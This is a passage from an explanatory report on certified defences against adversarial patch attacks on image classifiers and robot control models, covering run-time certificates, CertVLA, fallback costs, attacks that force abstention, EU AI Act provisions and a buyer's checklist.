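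Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction can't change if the attacker stays within the certified limits, but they doubt that real attackers will do so, or that users who hear the word "guarantee" will understand this condition. Whether it is reasonable to assume that attackers will stay within the limits depends on the place. Staff at a checkpoint make it hard to use a poster-sized patch in front of a camera, but someone could easily cover a road sign at night.

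A certified label can also be wrong when the assumption holds. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that the classifier labels the benign image correctly. On ImageNet, MRCert mislabels 18.7% of benign images. If it labels a faded 80 sign as 60 and gives the same label under every combination of four masks, it will certify 60 with or without a sticker. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to VOT, which is about 10 points less accurate on clean images, but it also applies to MRCert.

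The published MRCert results don't include the number of certificates for wrong labels. For randomized smoothing on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that 70.1% of images had a certificate at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% had both a certificate and the right label, so one certificate in five was for a wrong label. At a radius of 0.75, this fell to one in ten, but the share of images with a certificate also fell, to 45.5%.

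Certified accuracy doesn't count certificates for wrong labels, so a buyer who plans to act on run-time certificates should also ask what share of certified predictions are wrong.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who sees them learns where successful attacks can't exist and can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This may be difficult in a car, since an attacker could learn which readings lack a certificate by watching when the car slows down.

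Run-time certificates also depend on the program that computes them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an error in an earlier program that certified individual outputs. To compare the leading label with its rivals, the program removed the leading score from the list, along with any score exactly equal to it. If two labels tied for first place, the program therefore ignored the tied rival and certified the output at every radius, although the slightest change to the input could have changed the label. A few ties would barely change the certified accuracy on a large test set, but one false certificate on a live input could be enough to cause an accident.

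### From one image to a whole run

A robot picking up an object acts on a series of images, and one bad action can ruin the task. If 95% of steps pass a run-time check and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a run pass is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. For 90% of runs to pass at every step, about 99.5% of steps would have to pass.

Steps in the same run aren't independent, since successive images show much the same scene. As with PatchCleanser's 666 checks, the share of runs that are certified depends on how the failures cluster, and could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. A tester therefore needs to count certified runs directly.

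In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) certify whole runs of robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next few movements. Each request to the model is a query. After each query, the robot carries out some of the movements, which changes what the cameras see, and then queries the model again.

Double masking can't be applied directly because it requires identical labels. A robot arm might move 10.0 cm under one mask and 10.1 cm under another, which makes no practical difference. CertVLA therefore measures how much two sets of movements differ and learns from clean runs how much difference is normal.

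The calibration has two stages. In the first, CertVLA adds mask j to an image that already has mask i and measures the change in the movements, d. It does this for every pair of masks throughout a set of clean runs, and records the 95th percentile for each pair as Q. Some pairs hide the object that the robot has to grasp, so they get a larger Q than pairs that hide the background. The second stage uses different clean runs and gives each one a score:

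S = max over queries of (min over first masks i of (max over second masks j of d/Q)).

A run has a low score if every query has at least one first mask under which the movements stay nearly the same, whichever second mask is added. CertVLA uses these scores to set a threshold, τ, so that a new clean run will score no higher than τ with at least a chosen probability.

In use, CertVLA looks for a first mask for which d/Q is at most τ with every second mask. If it finds one, the robot makes the movements predicted with that first mask, and the query gets a positive flag. Otherwise, the robot makes the most consistent movements found, and the query gets a negative flag. The run gets a certificate if every flag is positive. The certificate isn't available until the run ends, so a robot that should stop when protection is lost has to use the individual flags.

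### What CertVLA's certificate covers

The proof uses the covering mask set as PatchCleanser does. One of the second masks hides the whole patch, wherever it is, so the robot's movements are close to those the model would choose with the patch hidden. This holds for any patch content, even if the patch appears in a different place at each query, as it would when the camera moves.

The robot's movements with the patch hidden may be wrong, because the masks used in the comparison also hide other parts of the scene. PatchCleanser has the same weakness at the survivor exit, where it returned "120" for the photograph with two 80 signs because the masks hid both of them. If two masks hide the cup, the robot may reach consistently for the wrong place and still get a positive flag. The certificate therefore covers consistency of action, not task success.

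Lu and colleagues can guarantee success only by also assuming that every run whose movements are all consistent in this sense completes the task. Testing can support this assumption for a particular robot and task, but CertVLA's flags don't establish it.

The threshold involves another compromise, because permitting fewer rejections raises it and lets the certificate allow larger differences between movements. In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues set the permitted rejection rate to 0.5, so CertVLA can deny a certificate to up to half of clean runs.

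They tested CertVLA on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, with ten trials:

| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| No patch | 90% |
| Patch, no defence | 40% |
| Patch, with CertVLA | 60% |
| Patch, with CertVLA and a certificate for the whole run | 30% |

The 30% in the last row is three runs out of ten. With so few trials, its exact 95% interval extends from about 7% to 65%, and the improvement from four successes to six could easily be chance.

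Simulated tests gave higher figures. Across four groups of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of runs under patch attacks, and all of those runs were certified. π0 completed 83.5%, but only 61.8% of all its runs were both successful and certified. The OpenVLA-OFT figure is surprisingly high because a rejection rate of 0.5 puts the threshold near the median score of the clean calibration runs, so about half of similar runs should be rejected. Unless many runs had tied scores, the test runs probably differed from the calibration runs.

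Lu and colleagues counted certificates during runs with particular patches, so these certified rates, unlike certified accuracy for images, aren't worst-case bounds. Each certificate is valid for its own run, but a patch designed to produce negative flags could reduce the number of runs that get a certificate. A worst-case rate would require something like round-trip certification for the whole run, which would be much harder than for a single image because each patch can move the robot differently and so change every later image.

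## How to cost the fallback and decide on deployment

Suppose a mapping company uses a classifier to read speed limits from 100,000 photographs of road signs a day, taken by cameras in delivery vans. Someone could put a sticker on a sign to get a wrong limit onto the map, so the company is considering a certified defence. The cost of the defence depends mainly on what the company does with photographs that have no certificate.

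### Three ways to use a certified defence

The simplest design accepts every answer, as PatchCleanser does. Nothing goes to a fallback, so the certification gap (the share of photographs that the defence classifies correctly but without a guarantee) creates no extra work. In this design, certified accuracy is used only for planning.

If certified accuracy is 62%, at most about 38% of attacks should succeed, provided the photographs are chosen at random. But an attacker who knows the defence can run the certification check on photographs of several signs and pick one that fails, so ten attacks a day could cause ten wrong readings instead of about four.

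A certificate-only design accepts an answer only if it has a run-time certificate and sends every other photograph to a fallback. The operator therefore pays for the fallback on photographs in the certification gap and on misread photographs that have no certificate. For PatchCleanser on ImageNet, these two groups make up about 38% of all photographs.

An alert design accepts each answer unless the defence raises an alert. Its fallback cost depends on how often alerts occur, not on the gap between clean and certified accuracy for certified recovery.

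### A day's work

Suppose a person needs five seconds to read a sign. If 38% of the photographs have no certificate, the daily workload is

100,000 × 0.38 × 5 seconds = 190,000 seconds,

or about 53 hours. That is nearly seven people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Checking every photograph by hand would take 139 hours, so the certificates save 86 hours a day.

This example is optimistic, because run-time certificates are rarer than PatchCleanser's certificates on test images. The table therefore uses MRCert and the one-mask detector described earlier. All percentages are for ImageNet and a 32-pixel patch. The comparison is rough because the defences use different classifiers.

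| Design | Defence | To the fallback, no attacks | Hours a day | To the fallback, every photograph attacked | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | PatchCleanser | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Certificate-only | MRCert | Up to 60.5% | 84 | Up to 84.4% | 117 |
| Alert | One-mask detector | 24% | 33 | Up to 100% | 139 |

MRCert's percentages are upper limits because some wrong labels also get certificates, and those photographs never reach a person.

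Certification also takes computing time. MRCert would need 68 hours to process 100,000 photographs on one graphics card at the speed Zhou and colleagues report, so the company would need three cards running day and night. Comparable defences would take 76 to 82 hours. Attacked photographs may take longer, because they fail MRCert's first test and need combinations of more masks. Based on the timings of Xiang and colleagues, the same photographs would take about 19 hours with PatchCleanser, which issues no certificates in use, and 28 minutes with their undefended classifier.

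For the mapping company, labour costs far more than computing. At illustrative prices of $1 an hour for a graphics card and $30 an hour for a person, MRCert would cost $68 a day in computing and up to $2,520 in labour. A slow defence may be the cheapest when people check the uncertified photographs, because each extra percentage point of photographs certified saves about $42 a day in labour, enough for 42 more hours of computing.

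### Total utility and total cost

Lorenz and colleagues give two formulas for a system that abstains on a share a of its inputs. The first is for utility, which here means the share of correct answers:

u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback.

The second is for the average cost of an input:

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback.

The system runs the model on every input but uses the fallback only when it abstains, so the average cost per input is the model's cost plus the abstention rate, a, times the fallback's cost. In the MRCert example, the model costs about 0.07 cents per photograph, a person costs 4.2 cents, and a is at most 0.605, so the average is at most about 2.6 cents per photograph.

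The utility formula can give the wrong result if u_model is the model's average accuracy on all inputs, because in a certificate-only design the model answers only the certified ones, which are usually easier. Suppose a is 0.38, certified answers are right 99% of the time and people are right 97% of the time. The system is then right on 98.2% of photographs. If the company instead used the model's accuracy on all photographs, say 94%, it would calculate an overall accuracy of 95.1% and overestimate the system's errors almost threefold. For the same reason, it should measure people's accuracy on uncertified photographs, which may be blurred or partly hidden.

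Lorenz and colleagues assume that the model is much better than a fallback that works within the same budget, so utility falls as the system abstains more. That is reasonable when the fallback is a simple program. When the fallback is people, they may be more accurate than the model. Abstaining then raises utility, and the deployer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the wages.

### When a check is worth its cost

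For an uncertified photograph, let q be the chance that someone has attacked it, s the chance that the attack succeeds if nobody checks, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of the fallback. Accepting the answer costs q × s × L on average. If the fallback is always right, escalating costs c and prevents that loss. The company should therefore escalate when

q × s × L > c.

Suppose a successful attack costs the company $1,000 and half of unchecked attacks succeed. A check costs 4.2 cents, so checking is worthwhile if more than one in 12,000 uncertified photographs has been attacked. With 38,000 uncertified photographs a day, that is about three attacks a day.

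If the company expects only one attack in 100,000 photographs, the expected loss is half a cent per photograph. Checking all 38,000 would cost $1,583 a day and prevent an average loss of $190. But if a wrong speed limit could contribute to a crash and cost $100,000, the expected loss would be 50 cents per photograph, and the company should check them all.

Nobody is likely to know q precisely, so it is easier to calculate the break-even value, one in 12,000 here, and ask whether attacks could plausibly be that common. The estimated attack rate should be for uncertified photographs, because attackers may concentrate on them. It should also allow for the possibility that attacks will become more common if attackers learn that the company has stopped checking.

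The rule needs a run-time certificate or an alert to identify which photographs to escalate. A company that uses PatchCleanser and accepts every answer can apply the rule only to groups of photographs. For example, it could check every reading of a type of sign that had low certified accuracy in tests and would be expensive to misread.

### When the fallback makes mistakes

A tired person may also misread a sign with a sticker on it. If the fallback is wrong on a share f of attacked photographs, escalating prevents errors on only a share s − f of them. With f at 10%, the break-even attack rate in the example rises from one in 12,000 to one in 9,600. If f is as high as s, escalating prevents no losses from attacks.

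Ordinary mistakes may matter more than attacks. Let e and g be the shares of ordinary uncertified photographs that the model and the fallback get wrong, and K the loss from such a mistake. The company should escalate when

q × (s − f) × L + (1 − q) × (e − g) × K > c.

In the traffic-sign study described earlier, the best network misread 6.3% of clean signs and had no certificate for 40%. It may therefore have misread up to 16% of the uncertified signs without any attack. If human checkers misread 3% of these signs and each mistake costs 50 cents, checking saves 6.5 cents per photograph. Checking costs only 4.2 cents, so the company should check these photographs even if nobody attacks a sign.

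Having people check uncertified photographs can also increase losses from mistakes. If the model misreads 2% of these photographs, people misread 3% and a mistake costs $10, each check adds an average loss of 10 cents on top of wages. The company would need to expect many attacks to justify checking.

If most of the benefit comes from catching ordinary mistakes, the company may not need certificates. It could instead send people the photographs on which the classifier is least confident. This usually takes much less computation, but an attacker can make a classifier confident of a wrong answer.

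### Choosing how often to abstain

Many systems have a threshold that determines how often they abstain. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) count abstaining on an unattacked input as an error. They prove that if a classifier with two labels and fixed boundaries between them abstains on more inputs, it makes fewer mistakes under attack but always more errors on unattacked inputs. The additional inputs it abstains on include some clean ones it would have labelled correctly and some attacked ones it would have labelled wrongly. This trade-off holds whichever region of inputs the designer adds, so only a better classifier or a sharper proof can improve both.

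The best confidence threshold for acting depends on the penalties for errors and for deferring. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) adds the penalties for a robot's errors to those for its deferrals and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. The best policy was to act every time when the penalty for an error was low, but to defer often when it was 20 times the penalty for deferring. The choice of threshold affected the results far more than the method of estimating confidence did.

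A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that audit medical records and pass some cases to a person. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At the mapping company, that 9.6-point difference would mean about 13 hours of work a day.

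Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest review policy that meets the target on one set of cases. They then test the same policy on new cases, because a threshold can fit the first set by luck. A company can do the same with a certified defence, but it should include attacked images in both sets.

### People, simpler models, safe stops and slower verifiers

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that always give an answer, possibly a worse one, and those that take more time or resources or give no answer.

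A person is often the most accurate fallback, but Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an image. Adding capacity is also slow, because hiring and training ten more people takes much longer than renting ten more graphics cards, which can be done in minutes.

A simpler model or a fixed rule costs almost nothing per image. For example, whenever a new reading has no certificate, the company could keep the speed limit already on the map, which a sticker can't change. If 98% of limits haven't changed since the last visit, this rule is right 98% of the time, but it is wrong on the changed signs, which are the ones the vans need to find. Average utility hides this failure, so the company should measure the fallback on changed signs separately.

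A safe stop means taking no action. The company could leave the limit off the map, and a login system could refuse access. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a medical program that asks for further tests instead of making a diagnosis. Stopping places little burden on the operator, but it also burdens the customer or patient, and c should include that burden.

A slower verifier tries to find a proof that the fast one missed. For a voting defence, it could use BagCert's finer condition, which certified more images from the same votes. If a slower verifier can certify a quarter of the uncertified photographs, it saves an average of about 1 cent of labour per photograph examined. If it costs $1 an hour to run, it is worthwhile when it takes less than about 37 seconds per photograph. The remaining three quarters still need people as a fallback.

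### When no fallback is fast enough

The mapping company can wait until the next day for a reading, but a car can't. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can read a sign from 50 metres away passes it 3.6 seconds later, so a remote worker who needs five seconds would answer after the car has passed the sign. That delay may be acceptable for a speed limit, because the car can slow down a little late, but not for a stop sign.

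If a car can't hand over to a driver, it must stop, follow a rule or act on an uncertified reading. Stopping may be dangerous on a fast road.

The choice of fallback matters even if the car rarely abstains. Gaus and colleagues simulated a robot that had to steer through a narrow passage and could wait safely when it was unsure. When they replaced waiting with driving straight on, collisions and total cost increased substantially. Their cost formula would not have reflected this, because it gives every deferral the same cost and assumes the fallback never fails.

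A driverless car could use the speed limit stored in its map when it can't certify its reading of a sign. But if the map's speed limit came from photographs of the same sign, a sticker on the sign may already have caused the mapping company's classifier to misread it. This kind of fallback is useful only if the same attack can't affect both readings.

If no fallback is safe and fast enough, the car can't act on a missing certificate, so a recovery defence that always returns a prediction is usually the better choice.

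### When the attacker targets the fallback

An attacker may be able to do enough damage by forcing the system to abstain, without changing a label. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans every new app for malware and sends uncertified results to human reviewers. Someone who makes the scanner abstain on a widely used piece of code could overload the reviewers and delay updates for everyone.

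The mapping company could have the same problem. Suppose it hires enough people for the usual 53 hours of checking plus 10%. An attacker who causes 3,800 more photographs a day to lose their certificates would use up the spare time, and any more than that would make the backlog grow every day. Putting stickers on that many signs would be hard, but uploading that many altered photographs would be easy if the company accepted them from the public.

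Tampering with the training data can make such an attack much more effective. Lorenz and colleagues report in their abstract that tampering with 1% of the data cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points on affected inputs, but in their detailed results a drop that large occurred only when the attacker controlled the whole training process. With 1% tampering alone, the largest drops were about 85 points for handwritten digits and 46 for traffic signs. The networks were small and the certificates covered slight changes to every pixel, so the figures may differ for patch defences.

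These drops would greatly increase the checking. In the traffic-sign test, the share of affected inputs with a certificate fell from 63.1% to 17.5%. If this happened to all 100,000 photographs, the daily work would rise from 51 hours to 115. In the worst digit test, the share fell from 88.3% to 3.5%, which would raise the daily work from 16 hours to 134. Reviewers may therefore be least prepared for an attack when the defence rarely abstains in normal use.

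Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because accuracy and certified robustness on unaffected inputs changed little. Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing methods for finding or removing this kind of tampering. Two found nothing, and in one test on digits the third raised the share of affected inputs with a certificate from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unaffected inputs.

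Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load. For the mapping company, that means 139 hours of work a day, or more than 17 people instead of seven. Few companies would pay that many people to wait for an attack. A cheaper plan is to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. The company can hold the photographs and let the map go out of date, or it can accept uncertified readings, which would let an attacker fill the queue and then change the labels.

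Lorenz and colleagues also call for worst-case limits on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. MRCert's round-trip certified accuracy provides one. It is 38.7% against a 16-pixel patch on ImageNet, so an attacker can force abstention on at most 61.3% of images. This limit holds even for a network trained on tampered data, provided that the tester measured that same network and the attacker changes only pixels within one permitted patch. Tampering that made certificates easy to remove with such a patch would lower the round-trip figure, so the tester might notice it.

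Some research on abstention leaves out these costs. Laidlaw and Feizi minimise a weighted sum of two error rates, one of which covers attacked inputs and never counts abstaining as an error. Al Makdah and colleagues use the same convention. By this measure, a driverless car that stops at every sign with a sticker on it would score perfectly under attack. A buyer should add the cost of forced abstentions to any such score.

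### Official requirements and documented deployments

There appears to be no documented commercial deployment of a certified patch defence, with or without a fallback. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research had remained at low levels of technology readiness. They also found that researchers rarely compare how much computing different methods need, although users need this information to choose one. This section therefore calculates costs from laboratory results and stated assumptions, and no operator has published accounts to check them against.

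Official rules mention fallbacks only in general terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suppliers may make them robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75* of the Act describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. The *10 robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

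Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act permits a backup plan but does not require one, and it sets no limit on how often a system may abstain. This is weaker than what Lorenz and colleagues describe when they write that European guidelines and legislation have adopted the combination of a model, a verifier and a fallback. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte and colleagues, finds shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions and is meant to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details. Until those standards are specific, a buyer has to put its own requirements for the fallback into the contract.

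### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a defence

A buyer can work through these steps in order and stop at the first one the defence fails.

1. **Describe the attack.** Write down the largest patch a real attacker could use, its shape, how many there could be and how close the camera gets. Reject the defence if its guarantee doesn't cover them.
2. **Read the proof.** It must apply to the answer the system actually gives. A supplier who advertises recovery but can prove only detection is selling a different product.
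3. **Find a fallback that is fast enough.** Time it from the moment the camera takes the picture. If there isn't one, consider only defences that always answer, and skip steps 5, 6 and 8.
4. **Test the exact network on your own images.** Measure the accuracy of the undefended model, then clean and certified accuracy with the defence, for each important class. Reject the defence if ordinary users would notice the loss of clean accuracy, or if a class that would be expensive to get wrong has almost no certificates.
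5. **Count the images that go to the fallback.** Do this for clean images and for attacks designed to force abstentions. Ask for a proven upper limit, and plan for the full load if there is none.
6. **Test the fallback on those images.** Include attacked images, and make people work at the speed they would have to keep up every day. Check that one attack can't fool both the model and the fallback.
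7. **Calculate the bill.** Add computing, labour and the cost to customers of delays or stops. Work out the attack rate at which the defence pays for itself, and compare it with using no defence and with checking everything by hand. Reject the defence if either is cheaper at every plausible attack rate.
8. **Decide what happens when the fallback is full.** Reject any plan that quietly starts accepting uncertified answers.
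9. **Fix the settings and test the whole system on new images.** Accept the defence only if it still meets the targets for accuracy, workload and cost.
10. **Watch the abstention rate after deployment.** A sudden rise may mean an attack, a dirty camera or a change in the images. Repeat the tests from step 4 whenever the supplier retrains the network.
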